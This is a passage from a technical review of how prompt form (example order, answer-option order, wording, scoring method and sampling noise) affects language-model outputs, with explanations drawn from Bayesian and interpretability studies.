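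Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the same examples. It then divides the probability of each answer by the probability that answer received for the empty input:

q(y) ∝ p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

Suppose the model gives the empty input probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Without correction, the model labels the review positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for negative, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes to negative. This makes sense because the model already gave "positive" a higher probability before it read the review, and the review lowered that probability.

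With no examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories from 43.9% to 73.9%. With four examples, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. But the standard deviation across sets of examples on film reviews fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points, and Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied a great deal with order after calibration.

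It seems more natural to describe GPT-3 as doing the task with a strong default answer than as changing its objective. In a bad order, "repeat the last label" would predict its answers better than "classify the review". But the review still moved the model's probabilities in the right direction, often by enough to sort reviews very accurately once someone corrected the cut-off. These were also base models, and the few-shot prompts never stated the task, so order could matter more than it would with an explicit instruction.

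### A smaller effect in 2025

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic recent comparison of the effects of example order and example selection. They tested fourteen open models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on classification tasks and on problems that need a written answer. For each task they drew ten sets of 8 to 28 examples, put every set in ten different orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets with the order held fixed, averaged over the orders. To hold the order fixed when the examples changed, they sorted each set alphabetically (by label first, in classification tasks) and then applied the same permutation to every set.

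Sensitivity to the order of examples averaged 1.97 percentage points, and sensitivity to the choice of examples averaged 2.25. The main conclusion is that order matters about as much as the choice of examples. The difference between the two was smaller for classification, where sensitivity to choice was about 9% higher, than for written answers, where it was 46% higher.

Both numbers are small compared with those from 2021. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, or 8 points for 24 orders. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 39 points, but that was an extreme case from one small model, whereas the 2025 figure is an average. Sorting news stories into topics gives a fairer comparison, because Lu and colleagues and *Order Matters* used the same dataset. In 2021 the standard deviation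 was 5 to 12 points for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and 1.7 points for the largest GPT-3. In 2025 it averaged 2.7 points. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 2021 figures also reflect changes in the set of examples. The most quoted numbers from 2021 were not typical, but the typical effect for small models has probably still shrunk by a factor of two to four.

GPT-5-nano was among the more order-sensitive models, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 across sets. Li, Wang and colleagues call it the most sensitive to order, which is true of the ratio between these two numbers, but three of the fifteen models had a larger order effect in absolute terms. GPT-5-nano's sensitivity came mainly from two tasks, with 6.1 points on sorting encyclopedia entries and 3.8 on sorting news stories, compared with about 1 point on school-level maths and on MMLU.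 The grid contains no reruns of an identical prompt, so some of this variation may be chance.

Order does seem to have a real effect in these models, because a good order keeps some of its advantage on new questions. Li, Wang and colleagues tried 128 orders on 1,000 practice questions and used the best one on the test. For classification tasks, its accuracy was about 99% of that of the best order on the test itself, but an average order is also close to the best. On one task, sorting newspaper articles by topic, Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.5% with an average order, 64.7% with the chosen one and 66.5% with the best, so choosing an order on the practice questions captured about half of the available gain.

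Good orders of examples did not transfer between datasets. Across nine models, the best order on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, averaged 43.9%, while an average order and an order taken from MATH, a harder set, both averaged 40.0%. Transfer from GSM8K to MATH also failed. But these results provide little evidence about whether order carries information, because the transfer appears to have applied only a permutation, such as "put the fifth example first", to entirely different examples. Lu and colleagues' comparison of models is a better test because it used the same examples throughout.

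Averages can also hide the effect. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested older models of up to 13 billion parameters. They added up to twenty examples, one at a time, in a hundred random sequences for each combination of task and model. Average accuracy levelled off after about eight examples, but accuracy within individual sequences kept fluctuating up to twenty.

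Newer models can still be very sensitive to order. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items to process together and placed most of the evidence at the start, middle or end. The gap between the best and worst arrangement was at least 40 points for every model, and around 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when most of the evidence came first, whereas GPT-3 had favoured the end. Random shuffles rarely group items this way, so users should normally expect smaller gaps.

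### Shuffling the answer options

Order can also matter in multiple-choice questions, where the model has no examples to learn from. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT were notably sensitive to option order on five benchmarks. When Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues shuffled the answers in MMLU for *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), every model they tested lost accuracy.

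A drop of this kind may occur because the model saw the benchmark during training and partly memorised the original order, rather than because it prefers certain positions. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used shuffling to check for memorisation and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with the original order than with shuffled ones. The paper suggests that the gap could come from earlier exposure to the original order or from the model's strong position bias.

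Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position bias more directly. They ran all of MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model without position bias would score the same each time. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst position:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five examples |
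|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models generally did better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for almost every model, though GPT-5.2 did worst when given five examples with worked reasoning. Models trained to reason at length before answering had almost no gap. The results also look better in English. On a Chinese version of the test, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

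A score for each position can still hide changes in individual answers. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models each question in six option orders and counted how often the content of the chosen answer changed at least once. It changed on 9% of questions for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 79% for the smallest model. These rates would rise with more orders, and some of the changes are due to chance. Two Gemini models changed their answers substantially less when they saw the same order six times, but the researchers did not run this control on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

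On the law school test that Ku used, frontier models were much steadier. After one shuffle, GPT-5's score went from 98.8% to 98.7%, with three answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The score of a small model with 7 billion parameters also changed little, from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 150 of its answers went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, together almost 30% of the test. Most of these changes may have nothing to do with order, since the same model, when asked unchanged questions five times each, gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them.

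GPT-5's scores on this test may also be too high to reveal a position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Tamba tested four commercial models and could detect the bias only where a model's ordinary accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

The bias involves more than a preference for certain letters or positions. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested models on questions with twenty options and found that shuffling the options mostly moved a model's answer among the three it already considered most likely. A full shuffle changed 17.8% of Qwen3 8B's answers. Shuffling only the other seventeen options still changed 15.3%, although the model gave those seventeen almost no probability. Both kinds of shuffle changed more answers when the model was less sure of its first choice. For questions with right answers, option order therefore seems to act mostly as a tie-breaker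 between answers the model finds similarly plausible, and rarely to make it pick an answer it had ruled out.

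## How much of the sensitivity comes from the way it is measured?

Researchers usually mark large sets of model answers with software, and the usual kinds of marking software are themselves sensitive to the format of an answer. If a new prompt layout leads a model to express a right answer in a way the software doesn't recognise, the score falls even though the answer is as good as before. At least some of the sensitivity described so far comes from this.

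### How rigid scoring goes wrong

Log-likelihood scoring looks up the probability of each permitted answer ("A", "B", "C" or "D") as the next piece of text and records the most probable one as the model's choice, without the model writing anything. This suits base models, which often carry on writing about a question instead of answering it. But it compares the permitted answers only with one another. If the model is about to write "The answer is B", almost all of the probability is on "The", and the choice depends on the small probabilities left for the four letters. Those may favour the wrong letter, and a change of layout can easily change their ranking.

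First-token scoring lowers some models' measured accuracy much more than others'. *Look at the Text* (2024) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% when the software compared first-token probabilities and 50.8% when it used the model's written answer. Mistral 7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores also depend more on the prompt's format than scores from written answers do.

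Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced one such failure in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case Qwen3 4B wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The software computed the forecast from the first position alone, where the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way predicted a reader's success no better than chance. They became modestly informative when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply, so that a number had to come next.

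The other common method is string matching. The model writes freely, and software searches the reply for a pattern such as "answer is (B)". *ABCD* (2026) used a standard pattern on a harder version of MMLU. The pattern matched over 95% of the replies from most models but only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of small formatting differences such as a missing space. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, at first gave zero to every reply without a well-formed pair of answer tags, but later added more lenient rules. A prompt that happens to elicit the expected pattern will score higher than an equivalent one that doesn't.

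### Using a model as the marker

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much prompt sensitivity would remain if the scoring method could recognise a right answer in any form. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers with rigid rules, where such rules existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, the judge decided whether the reply matched the reference.

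The most striking change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged across the templates from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Five of the twelve templates ask for the choice inside a phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction would not begin its reply with the letter. Comparing letter probabilities at the start of the reply penalises the model for doing so, which probably explains much of the variation.

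Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation between templates. They then had three students mark the answers one model gave under all twelve templates to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid rules | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates (human markers) |
|---|---|---|---|
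| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rules available | 0.81 | 88% |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks at the top, the correlations cover only the four open models. Including the commercial models raises the judge's correlation for GPQA Diamond from 0.50 to 0.90, but a few much stronger models will keep a ranking stable even when the scores are noisy. So 0.50 is a better guide to whether wording can reorder models of similar ability.

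Scoring rules can work well when they are flexible enough. On MATH, the software checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. On NarrativeQA, the rules count words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues use two older models to argue that prompt sensitivity was largely an artefact of evaluation all along. The standard deviation of Llama 2 7B's accuracy across prompts fell from 14.1 points under rigid rules to 1.8 with the judge, while its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For an early Mistral model, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0.

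That is a strong case about total scores. Hua and colleagues also cite the human marking in support, but it weakens the case about individual answers. The result was the same under all twelve templates for only 73% of questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement across twelve templates is a demanding test. The paper's agreement statistic (Fleiss' kappa, 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA Diamond) implies that two templates picked at random gave different results on at most 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA Diamond. Even so, marking software cannot have caused these differences, because people marked the answers. Chance is unlikely to have caused many of them either, because the researchers always took the model's most probable next word. On MATH, though, the templates also used different worked examples, so some of the variation there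 may be a response to content.

### Prompts that never state the task

An experiment can also create sensitivity by leaving out the instruction. Many studies, including those by Sclar and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, used prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, which typically show a text followed by a blank for its label. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* compared ten minimal prompts of this kind with ten that state the task and list the permitted labels. The models were three Llamas in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The table gives average accuracy for some of the base models under log-likelihood scoring, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets:

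| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Prompts with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama 2 13B, news topics | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

The MMLU result is consistent with missing instructions causing all of the sensitivity. But instructions made Llama 3.2 both worse and less stable on film reviews, and they lowered the accuracy of all three base models on news topics. The paper suggests that the news dataset and the models may explain those cases.

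Log-likelihood scoring works particularly badly with minimal prompts. Under these prompts the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the software was choosing between words that the model was very unlikely to write. Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.34 for Llama 2.

Base models remain sensitive to prompt format even when their written answers are scored instead. With instructions, the base Llama 3.1's accuracy on film reviews still had a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 1.3 points for the instruction-tuned version, which averaged 91% accuracy. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 still varied by 19.5 points, but this fell to 3.7 when the researchers added the markers that normally separate the user's text from the model's own. Two worked examples per label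 reduced the sensitivity most reliably across models and tasks.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In the middle layers, these classifiers did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with full ones, so the information needed for a right answer was mostly present whether or not the model answered correctly. But the classifiers learned the task from labelled examples, so their success does not show that the model had worked out its task. A minimal prompt, like the request to tidy a folder, leaves so much open that variation across wordings does not count against the content claim.

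### Running the same prompt twice

Even when the marking is good and the instruction is clear, two wordings may give different answers by chance, so researchers should attribute to wording only the disagreement beyond what chance would produce.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability a under one wording and b under another. Two runs of the first wording give different results with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of the second with probability 2b(1 − b). One run of each gives different results with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two quantities from the last leaves:

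[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] = (a − b)²

So the excess disagreement is the square of the change in the model's probability of being right. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues' figures give an excess of 10.6% (17.2% minus 6.6%), which means the probability of a right answer typically changes by about 33 percentage points (the root mean square). That is a large effect, and it is hard to see from the raw figure of 17.2%.

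The noise floor also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, so identical prompts nearly always produce identical answers. Suppose the answer is a single letter, and a rewording lowers the probability of the right one from 52% to 48%, with the rest on one wrong letter. If the model samples from these probabilities, the two wordings disagree only 0.16 percentage points more often than repeats of the same prompt do, which no ordinary experiment would detect. At temperature 0 the model goes from always right to always wrong. Tests at temperature 0 can therefore make a model look very sensitive when its probabilities have barely changed, and the results that Hua and colleagues' students marked may include cases like this.

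In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary between identical runs and between prompt formats. They ran models at temperature 0 on 150 tasks that require calling software functions with the right arguments. Over ten identical runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent results on one task, Llama 3.3 70B on three and Gemini 3.5 Flash on four. The researchers then tried four variants of each prompt, which changed the spacing, added neutral labels or added a generic reminder to use the tools. Average accuracy changed by at most two points.

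The paper's main claim is that these changes cause 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning does, but this compares variation in individual answers with variation in total scores. The appendix has fairer figures. For the small Llama, two wordings gave different results on roughly 2.6% of tasks, and two identical runs did so on about 0.1%. The figures were about 3.4% and 1.2% for Gemini, and about 1% in both cases for the large Llama. So there is a small but real effect for two of the three models.

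Chen and colleagues also show that format errors are not always an artefact of marking. If the software cannot read a function call, the function does not run, even if the model's intention was sensible. Malformed output made up 30% of the small Llama's failures, 7% of the large Llama's and under 1% of Gemini's. A lenient judge would hide this practical fault, though the fault does not suggest that the model has a different goal.

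Language models used as judges are a useful test case, because they answer from a short list of labels and usually have clear instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models 880 items to judge, each under two wordings of the instruction, and repeated each wording unchanged. The table shows how often four of the models gave the same rating when scoring the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5:

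| Model | Same rating, different wordings | Same rating, identical prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 99.2% | −22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 91.6% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.0% | 90.2% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 72.0% | 74.2% | −2.2 |

Without the repeats, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro would look equally sensitive to wording, but the repeats show that nearly all of DeepSeek's inconsistency could be chance. This does not show that DeepSeek is robust, because a model that often disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose when the wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from cases where self-agreement is below 90%. In an early pilot, a wrong setting lowered self-agreement to 86% and hid the whole effect.

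In the remaining cases, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points on coherence, 6 on whether a statement is factually correct, and 3 to 5 on choosing the better of two texts. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two drops clearly exceeded their two-point threshold. No one independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment, so a slightly different standard of "coherence" could explain part of the 18-point drop.

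These results do not undermine the use of a judge in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where Hua and colleagues used the same judging prompt for every template and gave the judge the correct answer. The judge agreed closely with the human markers on most benchmarks.

An experimenter who wants to show that a fact in a prompt changes a model's aim should compare the change with the effect of an ordinary rewording, as well as with reruns. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. In a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 models, 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style exceeded the variation from repeated sampling, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

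### Which findings hold up

The largest swings in total scores are the least trustworthy. Most came from models released before 2024, and many came from log-likelihood scoring or from prompts that stated no task. In Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task, removing two colons raised the score under one scoring method and lowered it under the other, so neither score is a good measure of how well the model could do the task. For Llama 2, better grading alone removed nearly nine tenths of the standard deviation that Hua and colleagues measured. Some of the earlier effects were surely real, but we can infer little from their size about instruction-tuned models that write out their answers.

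For small instruction-tuned models, prompt format still has a moderate effect on individual answers when people do the marking and when researchers subtract the noise floor. The effect is larger on questions that are hard for the model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures sensitivity by how parts of the input combine to affect the output, and its results fit the expected pattern. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models and in those with supervised fine-tuning, and worked examples in the prompt reduced it.

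There is less evidence on recent commercial models, and it points to a smaller effect. Their total scores hardly change, and on function calls rewording changes perhaps one result in fifty beyond chance. The clearest exception is the coherence ratings, where rewording still lowered Claude Opus 4.7's agreement by 18 points after the correction for noise, compared with 3 points on factual statements. For strong models, the remaining sensitivity seems to be mostly in judgments without a clear right answer, which accuracy tests don't cover.

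## Why does form affect the output, and does training remove the effect?

Some sensitivity to form remains after careful marking and repeated runs. The simplest explanation is that developers train language models to predict text, and the form of a text helps to predict what comes next. A page with numbered questions and a blank after "Answer:" is probably an exam, so a short answer should follow. An unpunctuated line in lower case is more likely to be a chat message. Layout and wording correlate with author, genre and task, so a model that ignored them would predict worse. This training doesn't teach the model to stop using such cues when the text is a request.

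### Trained to predict text

McCoy and colleagues use this idea to predict where models will fail. They argue that we should understand a model through the problem it developed to solve, which is next-word prediction over Internet text, even when people use it for something else. Their analogy is human back pain, which arises partly because we walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four.

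The argument uses Bayes' rule. To choose an output for a given input, an ideal predictor maximises

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits this input, and the second measures how common the output is as a piece of text. When a task has only one right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher, the first factor alone should determine the output. But models estimate it imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible and models tend to favor the more common one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if models calculated the two factors separately, not that models actually do so.

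They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mechanical tasks in which the right answer was either an ordinary sentence or an unlikely jumble of words. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy:

| Task | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
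| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4's mistakes often turned unusual text into more common text. When a coded message read "I will not give up even for a monument", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "moment". The wording of the prompt also changed the answers by making related words more probable. One message began "This decision was influenced by", and GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by", apparently because the prompt had mentioned ciphers and decoding.

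McCoy and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by asking the models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. One version of the prompt gave only the arithmetic. Another first stated that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a control version began with an uninformative sentence about returning an answer based on an input. Both models did much better with the prompt that mentioned temperature than with either of the others.

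The sum doesn't require the sentence about temperature, so a competent reader would do equally well without it. The models probably did better with it because they could do the sum and were more likely to do it properly in the setting where they had usually seen it. They might instead have remembered temperature pairs from the Internet. To make this less likely, the researchers used only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of Internet text, though they can't rule out memory entirely.

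These experiments used 2023 models and plain prompts, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. They also left instruction tuning out of the analysis, guessing that this much shorter phase of training shapes a model less than pretraining does. That guess is doubtful for the effect of form, since *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* reports that instruction tuning made one model's written answers far steadier.

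### Working out the task from the prompt

If a model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, the form of the prompt is evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They suppose that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as "short biography", which governs how one word leads to the next. To predict well, a model must work out the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it then averages over the concepts that might lie behind it:

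P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. (Xie and colleagues write it as an integral.)

A made-up case shows how layout could affect accuracy in such a model. Suppose the training text contains equal numbers of answers by experts, who are right 95% of the time, and by amateurs, who are right 60% of the time, and that experts use a certain layout three times as often as amateurs do. With a neutral layout, the model gives each kind of author a probability of 50% and the right answer a probability of 77.5%. With the same question in the experts' layout, the odds become three to one in favor of an expert, and the probability of the right answer rises to about 86%.

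Xie and colleagues are mainly interested in why worked examples help at all. A few-shot prompt is an odd document. A biography normally goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, whereas a list of examples goes from "Albert Einstein was German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". These jumps count as evidence against the right concept, and so may the choice of separator. Their theorem gives a condition under which the model finds the right concept anyway. For every wrong concept θ, the right concept θ* must satisfy

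Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side adds up, word by word, how strongly one example favours θ* over θ on average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from data. The right side allows for the worst-case misleading evidence from the join between examples, and its ε_delim term covers the separator. If the condition holds, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's predictions become as good as possible.

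The separator's share of the allowance depends on how much better it fits wrong concepts than the right one. If it can be twice as probable under a wrong concept at some point in the text, ε_delim is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.4. Each example's evidence must then favour the right concept by more than four to one. The condition compares amounts per example, so when it fails, more examples do not help, though longer ones do. The question mark that ruined GPT-4o's score in Su and colleagues' experiment may be a real case of a misleading separator. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prompt that fails it may still work.

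The theory also complicates the argument that an ideal learner would ignore the order of examples, because that argument assumes the examples are independent. In ordinary documents each sentence depends on the ones before it, so even a perfect predictor of documents would treat a list of examples as a connected sequence, in which order can matter. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts, then gave a four-layer network sets of four examples in all 24 orders. Accuracy differed by 10% to 40% between the best and worst orders of the same set. The theorem concerns very long lists of examples and does not predict differences of this size. This network was also the weakest they tested, so some of the variation may be error.

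Two other results support the central idea. Worked examples did not improve the network's predictions when every training document came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer, or when the prompt used concepts absent from the training text.

The Bayesian account explains why form affects the output, and why stating the task often reduces the effect, since a clear instruction leaves the model less to infer from the layout. But it also implies that models trained on similar Internet text should draw similar conclusions from the same layout, so a format that helps one model should usually help another. Sclar and colleagues found that this happened only slightly more often than chance. Some of the sensitivity may well be sensible inference from the form of the prompt, but much of it seems to be specific to each model and to reflect no useful information.

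### What happens inside the models

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. After each layer, every word has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far at that word. If two equivalent prompts produced the same hidden state at the point where the answer begins, and the later layers used only that state, their outputs would be the same.

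Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use this fact to derive a limit on how much the output can vary. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to the next word y. When the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

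log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient ∇log π records how fast the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so approximately

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If a network brought equivalent prompts together, the distance ‖h₁ − h₀‖ would be small, and the difference in output would have to be small too. Liu and Chu show that pictures of the same kind of object move closer together through most of an image classifier's layers. They then ran 500 questions from each of several datasets through 11 language models, using twelve prompt templates, and found that equivalent prompts moved apart instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70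 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose.

This is only a partial explanation, because a high upper bound allows a large difference in output but doesn't guarantee one, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only when the two states are close. The comparison with the image classifier is also unfair, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and it would grow if the hidden states became longer from layer to layer. Their templates also differ in more than form. Some end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so a competent reader would expect different words to come next.

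Liu and Chu also changed the hidden states directly. At a chosen layer, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of its equivalent, then let the rest of the network run as usual. In Qwen1.5 4B, without the swap, the right answer's log-probability differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about twelve in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they made the swap a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73, a factor of about two, three quarters of the way through. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

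Liu and Chu conclude that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity. But their experiment copied one prompt's hidden state into the other's run, which would bring the outputs closer together whatever had caused the gap, so it mainly shows where in the network the difference is. Overwriting the states at every word would have eliminated the gap. The gap that remained probably came from earlier words, which later layers can still use.

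Their comparison of different changes to the prompt is more useful. In most models, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Their suggested explanation is that typos break familiar words into unfamiliar fragments. However, the main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words matters more than shifting their positions.

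Distances between hidden states do not show whether a model has identified the same task under both prompts. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied this more directly in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced the year before. The method examines attention heads, which move information from one word to another. The researchers recorded each head's average output while the model successfully performed a task from worked examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which made the prompts useless, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. The heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer carried information about the task. Adding together the recorded outputs of the top 20 heads gives a function vector. When the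 researchers add this vector to the model's activity about a third of the way through its layers, the model tends to perform the task even though the prompt does not specify it.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method from examples to instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used about 50 simple tasks, and replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative text of similar length and probability. In the best models, the new vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts that contained neither instructions nor examples. But the models relied on mostly different heads for instructions and for examples. The two sets of top 20 heads had 7 in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models.

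An overlap of 4 is small but not accidental, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping and acknowledge that their method cannot rule out a common representation of the task. They usually got better results by adding both vectors than by adding either alone, which suggests that the two carry different information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

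Replacing an instruction with examples is a much bigger change than rewording it, and arguably changes the content, because the reader has to work out the rule from the examples. Davidson and colleagues also tested a smaller change by using both short and long instructions for each task. Instruction length made little difference to which heads ranked highest, and the heads' activity was more alike under short and long instructions than under instructions and examples. For simple tasks, then, rewording an instruction seems to leave the model's internal representation of the task mostly intact.

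*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* supports a similar conclusion, using classifiers trained on hidden states. The classifiers' accuracy depended little on whether the prompt was minimal. In the newer Llama models, it peaked around layer 20 and then fell, often to near chance by the end. The researchers infer that underspecified prompts reduce accuracy mostly late in the network, when the model turns what it has computed into words.

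This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Liu and Chu's finding that the hidden states of equivalent prompts move steadily apart, because the two studies measured different things. A distance reflects every difference between two hidden states, including traces of wording that don't affect the answer. The classifiers detected only the answer, and the researchers trained new ones for each prompt, so they would have succeeded even if changing the prompt had shifted all the hidden states. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples produced more similar activity in later layers, where Liu and Chu found growing distances. But Davidson and colleagues compared the direction of the activity, not its size, and averaged over many prompts, which removes the quirks of individual wordings.

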